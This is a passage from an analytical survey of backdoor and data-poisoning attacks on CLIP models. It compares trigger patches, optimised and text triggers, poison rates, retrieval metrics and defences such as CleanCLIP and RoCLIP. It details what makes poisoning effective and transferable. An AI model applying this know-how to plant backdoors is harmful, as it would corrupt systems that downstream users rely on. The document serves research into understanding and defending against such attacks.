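In 2021, Carlini and Terzis varied the size of the patch. They used 75 poisoned pairs, trained eight models for each size and measured the result with the z-score.

| Patch, in pixels | Share of a 224 × 224 image | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.008% | No effective backdoor |
| 4 × 4 | 0.03% | The attack begins to work |
| 16 × 16 | 0.5% | Significantly stronger than 4 × 4 |
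| 32 × 32 | 2% | No significant gain, and possibly a decline |

These sizes refer to the small image that the encoder receives. In a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, the 16-pixel patch would be a square about 286 pixels wide.

With only 75 poisoned pairs, the models learned the backdoor partially, so patch size could still affect the result. A 4 × 4 patch might work as well as larger ones with 1,500 pairs, but this experiment doesn't test that. Liang and colleagues found a similar plateau under very different conditions. They fine-tuned OpenAI's pretrained CLIP with 1,500 poisoned pairs and a patch designed by computer search, and tried widths from 4 to 64 pixels. The ASR rose steeply up to 16 pixels and then stayed level. Because the two results agree, 16 × 16 is a sensible default, and both Bansal and colleagues and Huang and colleagues use it.

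Placing the trigger patch in a fixed corner worked better than placing it at random with fewer than about 300 poisoned pairs, but worse with more. Carlini and Terzis had expected the fixed corner to be easier to learn. A 16 × 16 patch can sit in 43,681 positions on the image, and 75 examples cover very few of them. With more examples, the model can learn to recognise the patch wherever it is.

The patch's position at test time also matters. Models trained with the patch in one corner responded less when it appeared elsewhere, while models trained with random positions responded equally well wherever it appeared. Testing only in the training corner therefore overstates how well the attack would work with, for example, a sticker in a photographed scene.

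Carlini and Terzis describe random placement as "orders of magnitude more effective" at the higher poison counts. This can't refer to the z-score, because fixed placement already reached 2.5 with 75 pairs and the highest possible score is about 6.6.

### The same triggers on two image encoders

Huang and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of triggers in models trained from scratch. They trained the models on CC3M with two image encoders, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 vision transformer.

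| Trigger | Poison rate | ASR, ResNet-50 | ASR, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% for ResNet-50, 0.1% for ViT-B/16 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Clean-label patch | 0.07% | 95.0% | 19.0% |
| WaNet | 0.1% | 83.8% | 12.2% |
| Nashville filter | 0.1% | 78.7% | 41.4% |
| Blended | 0.1% | 75.9% | 95.8% |
| SIG | 0.1% | 67.3% | 82.9% |
| BLTO | 0.1% | 98.3% | 13.2% |
| Three triggers, one target | 0.1% | 79.5% | 28.5% |
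| Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | 74.7% | 36.2% |

The patch attack used ten times as much poison on the transformer as on the other encoder, which may explain why it seems to work equally well on both. The clean-label patch and the warp each used the same poison rate on both encoders, and their attack success rates were more than 70 percentage points lower on the transformer.

The score for BLTO, a trigger produced by a specially trained neural network, also drops, to 13.2%. This is poor evidence about the trigger, because something probably went wrong in that training run. The transformer poisoned with BLTO classified only 6.4% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 15.2% to 15.7% for the other poisoned transformers. The same problem doesn't explain the warp's low score, since that model's clean accuracy was a normal 15.2%.

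The last two rows combine the patch, the filter and the warp. On the transformer, these three triggers averaged 51% when used separately, but reached only 28.5% and 36.2% when combined. If the three triggers shared the 0.1%, each had only about a third as many examples, which could explain the difference.

The ranking of the four standard triggers tested at 0.1% nearly reverses between encoders. The warp and the filter rank highest on the ResNet-50, while the blend and the stripes rank highest on the transformer. The rank correlation between the two encoders is −0.8, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite orders.

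### Why the ranking shifts

One possible explanation is that the encoder's design makes a warp harder for a vision transformer to learn. The transformer converts each square of the picture into a vector before comparing squares. A blended picture or a set of stripes changes a given square in much the same way in every poisoned image, but a warp moves edges by a few pixels, so its effect on a square depends on what the square shows.

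But Huang and colleagues got much the same reordering with a ResNet-50 by changing only the dataset. This table ranks the four triggers from highest to lowest ASR in each of their set-ups, all at a poison rate of 0.1%.

| Trigger | ResNet-50, CC3M | ResNet-50, CC12M | ResNet-50, RedCaps | ViT-B/16, CC3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Nashville filter | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Blended | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
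| SIG | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The order for the ResNet-50 on RedCaps, a collection of Reddit images, is the same as for the transformer on CC3M. The encoder may still matter, but these results don't show that transformers in general resist warping. Each rank also comes from a single model, so some of the changes in rank could be due to chance.

In the 2023 results of Bansal and colleagues, three triggers worked almost equally well. With a ResNet-50 and 1,500 poisoned pairs in CC3M (0.05% of the data), the patch succeeded 99.94% of the time, the blend 99.45% and the warp 99.17%. Only the clean-label patch was clearly lower. Because the other three succeeded nearly every time, the test can't show which is easiest to learn.

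The attacks reached these high scores with less poison than Huang and colleagues used for the blend and the warp, so the training, which had over 20 times as many weight updates, probably made a difference. The clean-label patch also went from 16 percentage points behind the warp in 2023 to 11 points ahead of it on the ResNet-50 in 2025.

Triggers with the same name can also differ. Bansal and colleagues blended in random noise, while Huang and colleagues blended in a picture of Hello Kitty. The noise might be easier for a model to pick out, because fine-grained noise is rare in ordinary photographs and a cartoon's shapes and outlines resemble normal image content, though neither group compared the two.

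A different set of test pictures can change the order, even without retraining. *BadCLIP++* (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP with 0.3% of the pairs poisoned and tested the same models on ImageNet and on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes.

| Trigger | ASR on ImageNet | ASR on ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Blended | 99.62% | 88.88% |
| WaNet | 98.37% | 86.52% |
| Patch | 97.00% | 97.70% |
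| SIG | 89.48% | 82.76% |
| SSBA | 50.28% | 56.22% |

The patch moves from third place to first. The warp may do worse on drawings because they often have large blank areas, where bending the image changes nothing. SSBA, whose pattern differs from image to image, succeeds on only about half the ImageNet test images even at this high poison rate. This fits the idea that models learn a trigger more easily when it always looks the same.

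A fairer comparison would measure how many poisoned samples each trigger needs to reach a fixed ASR, such as 50%, because differences between triggers are hard to see when scores are near 100%. Testing four triggers on two encoders at five poison counts, with three runs each, would mean training 120 models, or about 12,000 GPU-hours on CC3M.

### Triggers designed by optimisation

A person chooses the standard triggers before training starts. An optimised trigger comes from a computer search. The attacker takes a finished model with weights $\theta_0$, keeps those weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of the trigger $\Delta$ until the model already responds to it in a useful way. Only then does the attacker poison the data and train:

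$$
\Delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\Delta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{trigger}}(\Delta;\theta_0), \qquad
\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}(\Delta^{*}))
$$

The first loss is low when triggered images lie close to the target class in the embedding space. The second is the ordinary CLIP loss on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ that contains the trigger. Because the model already tends to confuse the trigger with the target before training, training has to change the model less.

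BadCLIP (2024) searches for a trigger that moves images towards banana captions and photographs of real bananas. Liang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's weights, has data similar to its training data and can control the training. In the usual fine-tuning set-up, with 1,500 poisoned pairs in 500,000, the trigger reached an ASR of 98.81%, compared with 96.34% for a plain patch.

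A 2.5-point lead of one model over another is weak evidence that optimisation helps. The larger lead in the paper's abstract, 45.3 points, is BadCLIP's lead over the next-best attack after a defender has tried to repair the model. As in other fine-tuning attacks, the 0.3% poison rate isn't comparable with rates for training from scratch.

The gap is much wider under a linear probe, where Liang and colleagues report 99.14% for BadCLIP and 0.18% for the plain patch. *BadCLIP++*, a later paper from some of the same researchers, reports only 76.00% for BadCLIP under a linear probe, with the same starting model, poison rate and zero-shot ASR. BadCLIP still beats the plain patch by a large margin in both papers, but the 23-point difference between the two measurements means that a lead of a few points in such tables is weak evidence that one attack is better.

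#### The missing baseline

The clean model's attack success rate matters more for an optimised trigger than for a standard one, because the optimisation searches for a pattern that the clean model already associates with the target. Neither BadCLIP paper reports this rate.

An experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests how large this baseline can be. To check a method of recovering hidden triggers, they searched for patterns that would make a CLIP model answer "great white shark", although nobody had planted a shark backdoor in it. The two patterns they found had ASRs of 45.37% and 13.09%. These patterns were not limited to a small patch, so the baseline for a 16 × 16 trigger may be much lower. If BadCLIP's trigger had a baseline of 40%, poisoning would account for about 59 percentage points of its 98.81% ASR.

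#### What the 99.99% includes

The headline result of *BadCLIP++* is an ASR of 99.99% in the same fine-tuning set-up, at a poison rate of 0.3%. The trigger resembles a small QR code. It is visible, but the paper argues that people are used to seeing such codes on posters and packaging. The attack also keeps the original caption and inserts a phrase about the target, where BadCLIP replaces the whole caption. The paper added the changes one at a time:

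| Version of the attack | ASR |
|---|---|
| BadCLIP, with replaced captions | 98.81% |
| Mixed captions instead | 63.22% |
| Trigger also optimised to move triggered images towards real images of the target | 84.30% |
| Trigger also optimised to make triggered images cluster together | 91.82% |
| Poisoned pairs also chosen for how well their captions match the target | 98.92% |
| Attacker also changes the training loss | 99.99% |

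The more natural captions lowered the attack's score by about 36 points, and the better trigger and choice of pairs made up the loss. With data poisoning alone, BadCLIP++ therefore scores 98.92%, almost the same as BadCLIP, and its contribution at that stage is the less suspicious captions. Gaining the last percentage point requires an attacker who controls the training, which is a different threat from one who can only change web pages.

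The paper calls the version without training control "black-box", which usually means the attacker can't see inside the model, but the search here still uses the weights of a released CLIP model. The attacker may not need the victim's exact model, though. In another test, the researchers designed the poison on CLIP with a ResNet-50 and used it to attack four other image-text models. They left out the special training losses and measured the ASR with linear probes.

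| Model attacked | Plain patch | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with ViT-B/32 | 0.05% | 89.26% | 98.74% |
| ALBEF | 39.91% | 76.08% | 78.87% |
| FLAVA | 51.43% | 82.80% | 86.11% |
| UniCL | 31.33% | 72.86% | 76.92% |

Both optimised triggers transfer well between models, so an attacker could design one on a public model and use it against another. The plain patch's linear-probe score of 0.05% on ViT-B/32 doesn't mean that it fails there in zero-shot classification, since its linear-probe score on the ResNet-50 was also close to zero.

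### Physical tests

In nearly all of these experiments, software adds the trigger to the image file. A printed trigger has to work despite changes caused by printing, lighting and camera angle, and even when objects partly cover it. *BadCLIP++* compared six attacks using printed triggers. Its own trigger succeeded 65.03% of the time and the plain patch 17.86%, while BadCLIP's trigger never succeeded.

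BadCLIP failed even though it scored 98.81% on image files. A search that adjusts pixel values may find a pattern that works only if those exact values are preserved, whereas a black-and-white code keeps its structure when a camera changes the colours. This is only a guess, since BadCLIP++ also differs from BadCLIP in its captions, choice of pairs and training.

The drop from 99.99% to 65.03% doesn't measure the effect of the camera alone. Clean accuracy was about 75% for every attack in the physical test but about 59% for most of them on ImageNet, so the physical test must have used easier pictures or a different set of classes. Still, the result shows that a near-perfect score on digital images is a poor predictor of the score in front of a camera.

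### Noisy Alignment

Optimisation can also target the layout of the poisoned picture. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, start from the observation that a triggered photograph of a panda still looks like a panda to the encoder. Let $u$ be the embedding of a picture of the target class, scaled to length one, and $v$ the embedding of the triggered panda before scaling. They split $v$ into a part of length $\alpha$ that points along $u$ and a remainder $v_\perp$ at right angles to it. The cosine similarity is then

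$$
\cos(v,u) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\lVert v_\perp\rVert^2}}.
$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and a remainder of length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Halving the remainder raises the similarity to 0.83, with $\alpha$ unchanged. An attack can therefore raise the similarity by making the encoder ignore the panda, as well as by strengthening the link between the trigger and the target. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier data-poisoning attacks only strengthened the link.

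The attack relies on a kind of contrastive learning that uses images without captions. The model learns to give similar embeddings to two random crops of the same picture. A poisoned picture combines a triggered image with an image of the target class, so that one crop may show the trigger and the other the target. The attacker needs some pictures of the target class and some other images, but no knowledge of the model or its training settings. The victim trains the encoder from scratch.

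On ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, the method's ASR was 1.2 to 45.9 percentage points higher than that of earlier data-poisoning attacks. The threat model allows a poison rate of up to 0.5%, 50 times the 0.01% of the best-known CLIP backdoor. But ImageNet-100 has about 127,000 training images, so 0.5% is roughly 630 images, about twice the 300 pairs poisoned in that CLIP experiment. At the same rate, CC3M would contain 15,000 poisoned pairs.

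The rate and the count are not directly comparable with CLIP's. The standard CLIP loss matches pictures to captions and never compares two crops of the same picture, so the attack's main mechanism is absent. Chen and colleagues extend their method to image-text training, but the gains on ImageNet-100 come from models trained on images alone.

The paper's introduction also says that corrupting one millionth of the training data can be enough to make a model misclassify a "backdoored test input". That figure comes from Carlini and Terzis's targeted poisoning attack, which used no trigger.

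### Concepts as triggers

*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) describes an attack that adds nothing to the image. The attacker chooses a concept that people can recognise in ordinary photographs, gives the target label to images that clearly show it, and fine-tunes CLIP on these images mixed with correctly labelled ones. The concept then acts as the trigger. The attacker needs access to the fine-tuning data and a way to find images that show the concept. Here too, the poison rate is a share of the fine-tuning data.

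Concept triggers are harder to measure than patches. Researchers can test the same photograph with and without a patch, but to test a concept they have to find photographs that already contain it, and the ASR will depend on how clearly an image must show the concept to count. Pictures that share a concept may also share a setting or a type of object, which could make even a clean model favour certain labels. Researchers therefore need to compare the poisoned model's ASR with a clean model's on the same pictures.

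When the trigger is a concept that occurs in ordinary pictures, clean accuracy and attack success are also harder to separate. Suppose a model classifies 60% of ordinary pictures correctly, and 5% of the test set happens to show the concept. If the backdoor works on all of those pictures and none belongs to the target class, clean accuracy falls by about three percentage points, even though nobody has altered the test images. A patch causes no such loss because it almost never appears in ordinary photographs.

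## What changes when the captions carry the attack?

Most CLIP backdoor studies put the trigger in the image because they test zero-shot classification, where the user supplies only a picture and the class descriptions stay fixed. In image search, the user types a query and the model ranks pictures by how close their embeddings are to the query's, so the trigger can be a word in the query.

Nearly all the attacks described so far also use false captions, so a false caption alone doesn't make an attack text-based. Researchers use that term for at least three designs:

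| Attack | What the attacker plants | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen captions | One picture with many captions about another class | Does the model misclassify that picture? |
| Class-to-class poisoning | Captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes | Does a search for sheep return aeroplanes? |
| Text trigger | Captions containing a certain word or phrase, with pictures of boats | Does any query containing it return boats? |

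*ToxicTextCLIP* argues that text makes a more durable trigger, since websites often compress or crop pictures but leave text intact. A poisoned text encoder can also affect other systems that reuse it, such as image generators. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Assimilation Matters* that most methods for checking a finished model for backdoors examine image encoders or classifiers.

### Hit@k and the rank of the target

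Suppose a researcher runs $Q$ queries, and the first target picture for query $i$ appears at position $r_i$ in the results. The two usual measures are

$$
\text{Hit@}k = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\mathbf{1}[r_i \le k], \qquad \text{average rank} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q} r_i.
$$

Hit@k is the share of queries with a target among the first $k$ results. A successful attack has a high Hit@k and a low average rank.

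Take ten searches for sheep, with aeroplanes as the target:

| | Position of the first aeroplane in each search | Hit@1 | Hit@10 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 15, 22, 30, 38, 41, 47, 55, 60, 72, 90 | 0% | 0% | 47 |
| After poisoning | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 30 | 0% | 90% | 7 |

The attack has failed by Hit@1 but has nearly always worked by Hit@10. Hit@1 matters more for a program that uses only the top result, and Hit@10 for a person looking at a page of thumbnails. A single search can distort the average rank. If the last search had put its first aeroplane at position 430 instead of 30, the average would be 47 again, and the attack would appear to have had no effect.

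Hit@k also depends on how common the targets are in the collection being searched. In a set of 500 pictures with 25 aeroplanes, a random order would put at least one aeroplane in the top ten about 40% of the time. With 50 targets among 3,900 pictures, the figure is 12%.

### Making a search for sheep return aeroplanes

In a 2023 paper, Yang and colleagues, who ran the sheep-and-aeroplane experiment described in the first section, tested three attacks. One linked a class of captions to a single picture, another linked a class of captions to a class of pictures, and the third planted two class-to-class links at once. They fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP for ten epochs on two datasets. Flickr-PASCAL has about 160,000 image-caption pairs, and COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with five captions each, has about 600,000. To plant one link, they poisoned 125 pairs in Flickr-PASCAL (0.08% of the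 fine-tuning data) and 1,420 in COCO (0.24%).

| Attack | Dataset | Query and target | Hit@1 | Hit@10 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | Flickr-PASCAL | Sheep, one aeroplane picture | 32.0% | 96.8% | 2.2 |
| One picture | COCO | Boat, one dog picture | 1.6% | 78.4% | 12.7 |
| One class | Flickr-PASCAL | Sheep, aeroplanes | 28.0% | 93.6% | 2.2 |
| One class | COCO | Boat, dogs | 1.2% | 51.6% | 15.3 |
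| Two classes at once | Flickr-PASCAL | Sheep, aeroplanes | 35.2% | 97.6% | 2.2 |
| Two classes at once | Flickr-PASCAL | Sofa, birds | 0.8% | 55.2% | 12.8 |

The test sets have 125 captions per class for Flickr-PASCAL and 250 for COCO, so 28.0% is 35 queries and 1.2% is three.

On COCO, OpenAI's original model put a dog first for one query (0.4%) and in the top ten for 35 (14.0%). After the class attack, Hit@1 rose to three queries (1.2%) and Hit@10 to 129. The original model's results come from Yang and colleagues' experiment with frozen encoders, and they are a better reference than the 2.4% baseline, against which the attack seems to have lowered Hit@1. Yang and colleagues computed that baseline with randomly chosen captions, some of which probably described dogs.

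The attack's success depends heavily on the choice of classes. The last two rows of the table come from one poisoned model, whose Hit@1 was 35.2% for one goal and 0.8% for the other. Yang and colleagues also tried every pairing of the 20 classes in PASCAL. The average rank was around ten in most cases, but "person" was a difficult target because many pictures in other classes, such as "chair", also show people, and their true captions counteract the poison. *MP-Nav*, a later paper on class-to-class attacks, also warns that choosing the concepts at random can make an attack fail.

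Poison also affects the two encoders differently. Yang and colleagues repeated the frozen-encoder test described earlier five times on Flickr-PASCAL, with these average results:

| Encoders free to change | Hit@1 | Hit@10 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 25.1% | 88.3% | 3.8 |
| Image only | 13.0% | 95.5% | 2.8 |
| Both | 20.8% | 95.8% | 2.4 |

The text encoder is more vulnerable by Hit@1, but the image encoder is more vulnerable by Hit@10 or average rank. One possible reason is that changing the text encoder can move a sheep caption so far from the sheep photographs that an aeroplane ranks first, though some captions hardly move. Changing the image encoder moves the aeroplane photographs closer to sheep captions, but real sheep photographs can still rank above them.

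Yang and colleagues' results are too unstable to show whether the image or text embeddings move further. The paper's main text reports that the image embeddings change more, as the first section noted. But when the team repeated the measurement five times, the text embeddings moved further, with an average cosine distance of 0.103 against 0.094 for the image embeddings. With one caption per image, the image embeddings again moved further.

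### ToxicTextCLIP: better captions and text triggers

*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) poisons CLIP while it trains from scratch on a million pairs from either CC3M or YFCC. The method is based on the idea that a caption about the target class also describes a background, and that an unsuitable background weakens the attack. It therefore favors captions whose background fits the target class, and generates more when there are too few. In a corpus of a million pairs, more than half of the ImageNet classes had too few captions for an attack that uses 30. This supports the suspicion that the 2021 experiments, which chose target classes at random, were harder than later ones that always used "banana".

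On CC3M the targeted attack described earlier succeeded 95.83% of the time, compared with 62.5% for captions chosen by Yang and colleagues' method. On YFCC the figures were 91.67% and 66.67%.

With only 24 pictures behind each percentage, the intervals are wide:

| Dataset | Existing method | 95% interval | ToxicTextCLIP | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 15 of 24 | 41% to 81% | 23 of 24 | 79% to 99.9% |
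| YFCC | 16 of 24 | 45% to 84% | 22 of 24 | 73% to 99% |

If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one on CC3M about 1% of the time, and the one on YFCC about 7% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which treats the pictures as independent). The better captions probably help, but by how much is uncertain. In the RoCLIP paper, ordinary captions succeeded for 15 of 16 pictures, but with 50 captions per picture instead of 35 and 24 epochs of training instead of ten, so more poison or longer training may make up for less careful captions.

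Nor is it clear which part of the method does the work. Without the selection step the attack succeeded on 21 pictures, and without the generated captions on 20, a difference of one picture. (The paper's text swaps these two results.)

The researchers appended a text trigger, either a rare two-letter string or a short sentence requesting high-quality results, to captions and paired them with pictures of boats. The attack using the two-letter string had 100 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data. For the baseline, they added the same triggers to randomly chosen captions.

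| Dataset | Trigger | Hit@1, baseline | Hit@1, ToxicTextCLIP | Hit@10, baseline | Hit@10, ToxicTextCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Word | 72.13% | 92.66% | 98.44% | 100% |
| CC3M | Sentence | 64.41% | 98.68% | 96.05% | 100% |
| YFCC | Word | 50.47% | 70.62% | 95.09% | 96.05% |
| YFCC | Sentence | 67.04% | 79.10% | 94.54% | 96.99% |

For the word trigger, the method beats random captions by about 20 percentage points at Hit@1 but by less than two at Hit@10, because random captions were already enough to put an image of a boat in the top ten results.

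The paper defines Hit@k as the proportion of target images in the top $k$, but its figures must be the share of queries that return a target image in the top $k$. With 25 boat pictures in the test set, Hit@1 as defined could never exceed 4%. All but three of the retrieval percentages in the main results match a whole number of successes out of 531, so there were probably 531 queries, and 92.66% is 492 of them. That is a large sample, but all the queries test one target class. The paper doesn't report how much the result varies between training runs.

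The targeted attack's success levels off at about 35 captions per picture on both datasets. On CC3M, 50 to 75 poisoned pairs were enough for the text triggers to bring Hit@5 and Hit@10 above 80%. On YFCC, the word trigger needed 75 pairs and the sentence trigger needed 250. Hit@1 is stricter and may need more poisoned pairs.

*ToxicTextCLIP* attributes the weaker results on YFCC to its noisier captions. The YFCC models also had much lower clean accuracy, at 11.0% compared with 33.4% for the CC3M models, though both figures come from CC3M's validation set, which favours the models trained on CC3M. A model that matches captions and pictures poorly may also retrieve boats poorly, with or without a trigger. The paper gives no score for ordinary searches, which would help show whether this contributed to the weaker results.

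### Ordinary words as triggers

A rare string affects only people who type it, so an attacker who wants to mislead ordinary users needs a common word. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models*, tested this in composed image retrieval, where a query consists of a picture and a sentence describing how the result should differ from it. They fine-tuned CLIP so that any query containing "flower" would return a picture of Hello Kitty. With three training runs per setting, the target appeared in the top ten this often:

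| How the attacker poisons the data | Hit@10 |
|---|---|
| Changes the target of every training example containing the word | 100% |
| Changes only some of them | 82.7% |
| Leaves them alone and adds altered copies of other examples | 65.3% |
| Leaves them alone and adds examples written by a language model | 4.1% |

In the lower rows, the training data still contains ordinary uses of "flower", from which the model learns the word's normal meaning. Clean data doesn't counteract a checkerboard patch in this way. The last two settings have the same number of ordinary uses, so the drop from 65.3% to 4.1% must come from the poisoned examples. An attacker who can only publish new web pages can't remove other people's uses of a word, so the 100% figure doesn't apply to them.

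### Can image-side and text-side rates be compared?

ToxicTextCLIP's 95.83% can be compared with other targeted poisoning results because it counts misclassified pictures in the same way. Hit@k figures can't be compared directly with image-backdoor success rates. An image backdoor succeeds when the target label ranks above up to 999 others, whereas a text trigger succeeds at Hit@10 when any one of 25 boat pictures ranks in the top ten. Someone also has to add a patch to a picture to trigger an image backdoor, while a user may trigger a text backdoor just by typing a common word unprompted.

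Zhang and colleagues compared both kinds of attack on one retrieval task, using the same number of poisoned examples for each. The last column is inferred from the percentages, which match whole numbers of successes out of these totals.

| Attack | Trigger | Hit@1 | Hit@10 | Hit@50 | Likely number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Image | 62.4% | 74.2% | 86.1% | 418 |
| Blended | Image | 45.5% | 64.1% | 83.7% | 209 |
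| Yang and colleagues' method | Text | 18.8% | 57.8% | 92.2% | 64 |
| Ordinary word | Text | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 219 |

Yang and colleagues' method comes last at Hit@1 but beats both image attacks at Hit@50. Its Hit@50 score of 92.2% is probably 59 of 64 queries, with an interval from 83% to 97%, so the lead is uncertain. The query totals also differ, which suggests the attacks were tested on different sets of queries.

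Results can change even more when another group rebuilds an attack. *Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026) reproduced five attacks, all starting from OpenAI's trained weights. Its version of ToxicTextCLIP reached a Hit@5 of 7.5%, and 21.5% after a search for better settings, whereas the original paper reports about 99%. Adding the trigger to a query made the target less likely to come first. The original attack trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on a million pairs, while OpenAI's model had already learned from 400 million and may be harder to change. But in a separate study, Yang and colleagues also started from OpenAI's weights and their poisoning worked, so the starting point can't be the whole explanation. Until someone repeats the original set-up, its high scores are evidence about small models trained from scratch.

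Xiang and colleagues also tested the image attacks on different tasks with the same model. Three of the attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time in classification but only 0.01% in image-text retrieval. *ToxicTextCLIP*, by contrast, reports a Hit@1 of 79.27% for retrieval with an image patch. The two retrieval tests must use different definitions of success, or the poisoned models must differ greatly.

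Swapping encoders between clean and poisoned models gave a clearer result. With a clean image encoder, the success rate of the three image attacks fell to about 10%, the level of an unpoisoned model on a ten-class test. With a clean text encoder, the attacks worked almost as well as before. Xiang and colleagues then did the opposite and modified only the text encoder. In their main test, triggered queries retrieved the target every time, but the attack had almost no effect on tasks that use only the image encoder. This attack has no poison rate because the attacker must alter the model directly. The result still shows that testing the image encoder alone can miss a text backdoor completely.

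A fairer comparison would put both kinds of trigger into the same model and search the same collection. *BadCM* (2024) comes close in design because it builds separate triggers for images and text but gives them the same goal, retrieving items with the attacker's chosen label. Researchers would also need to use the same number of poisoned pairs for each kind of trigger, report Hit@k for several values of $k$, and run the triggered queries through an unpoisoned model. That last check matters for both text and images because Wang and colleagues found features in OpenAI's CLIP that behave like backdoors although nobody planted them.

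## How is success measured once a defence is in place?

Papers on defences usually report both the attack success rate (ASR) that remains after the defence and the model's clean accuracy. Both are needed because a defence can stop an attack by damaging the model. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested several defences against an attack that makes an image search for one class return pictures of another. RoCLIP lowered the attack's score by 20.8 percentage points, and their own filter, TraceGuard, lowered it by 19.8. But performance on ordinary inputs fell by 59.0 points with RoCLIP and by only 0.5 with TraceGuard.

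Defenders can step in at three points:

| When | What the defender does | Examples | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Removes suspicious pairs | Outlier detection, TraceGuard | The dataset |
| During training | Weakens the influence of false pairs | RoCLIP, SafeCLIP, OTCCLIP | Control of the training |
| After training | Fine-tunes the finished model | CleanCLIP | The model and some clean data |

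A company that downloads somebody else's model can use only the last of these.

### Repairing a trained model

CleanCLIP, the method of Bansal and colleagues, fine-tunes a poisoned model on 100,000 pairs that the defender believes to be clean. It combines two losses:

$$
L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{pair}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{self}}
$$

Here $L_{\text{pair}}$ is the ordinary CLIP loss, and $L_{\text{self}}$ is a self-supervised loss that compares images and captions only with altered copies of themselves. This self-supervised loss failed to stop the patch when Bansal and colleagues used it during pretraining. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are normally both 1. The idea is that a backdoor depends on the link between images and text, so making the model relearn each separately should weaken the backdoor.

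These are the results for two triggers, in models trained on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs:

| Fine-tuning on clean data | ASR, patch | Clean accuracy, patch | ASR, warping | Clean accuracy, warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.94% | 19.06% | 99.17% | 18.83% |
| CLIP loss only | 99.8% | 18.49% | 98.0% | 17.87% |
| Self-supervised loss only | 0.9% | 13.05% | 0.02% | 12.79% |
| Both losses (CleanCLIP) | 10.46% | 18.10% | 0.1% | 18.69% |

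The second row is the most useful control because it shows that more training on clean pairs does almost nothing by itself, so the self-supervised loss must be responsible for the repair. Used alone, that loss removes the backdoor but reduces the model's accuracy by about a third.

An ASR of 10.46% is a large improvement, but it is still about a hundred times the success rate expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. An attacker who can try ten different pictures would expect about one to work.

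The result also depends heavily on the clean data. The patch still succeeded 53.0% of the time with 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, and 50.3% with 50,000. Bansal and colleagues also tried clean pairs from other datasets, with a higher weight on the self-supervised loss. The patch's ASR was 29.3% after repair with COCO and 2.5% with SBU Captions, a collection of captioned web photographs. The blended trigger's ASR, however, was 0% with COCO and 19.7% with SBU Captions.

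CleanCLIP seems to work better when the poison rate is lower. With 1,500 poisoned pairs, the ASR after repair was 24.66% for a model trained on 500,000 pairs, 10.91% for 1.5 million and 7.7% for 3 million. However, the paper gives conflicting accounts of the weight $\lambda_2$ in this experiment. The 7.7% matches a run with a weight of 8, while the main results give 10.46% for a weight of 1. At 500,000 pairs, a weight of 1 gave 24.66% and a weight of 8 gave 14%. With equal weights, the ASR roughly halved between 500,000 and 3 million pairs, compared with a fall of more than two-thirds in the published figures.

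The larger dataset also produced a better model, which may have been easier to repair. A cleaner test kept the dataset at 3 million pairs and varied the number of poisoned pairs. After repair, the ASR was 2.38% with 75 poisoned pairs, 3.66% with 300 and 7.7% with 1,500.

Bansal and colleagues poisoned OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning it. Repairing the model with 250,000 clean image-text pairs lowered the attack success rate from 94.6% to 17%, and clean accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%.

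Fine-tuning the image encoder of the CC3M models on 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs worked better still, lowering the ASR to between 0% and 0.17% for all four triggers tested. But this produces a classifier for one fixed list of classes, so it doesn't help a user who wants zero-shot classification.

### Changing how the model trains

A developer who trains a model from scratch can try to stop it from learning the poison. RoCLIP does this by breaking up the image-caption pairs. In every third epoch, it pairs each image with the most similar caption from a changing pool instead of the image's own caption. The pool holds about 2% as many captions as the dataset. A street scene with a false caption about bananas will then probably be paired with a caption about streets. RoCLIP also randomly alters the images and captions.

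On 1 million pairs, Yang and colleagues report that RoCLIP cut the success of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 12.5% and that of a patch backdoor from 78% to 0%. The smaller experiment on 100,000 pairs, described earlier for its test of random alterations, also tested the caption pool:

| Training method | ASR, targeted | ASR, backdoor | Linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 75% | 42.3% | 62.1% |
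| Caption pool only | 0% | 0.67% | 60.1% |
| Random alterations only | 12.5% | 0.33% | 72.9% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |

Random alterations alone protected the model almost as well and left it more accurate. The only evidence that the pool adds protection against targeted poisoning is a difference of two images out of 16, which could easily be due to chance.

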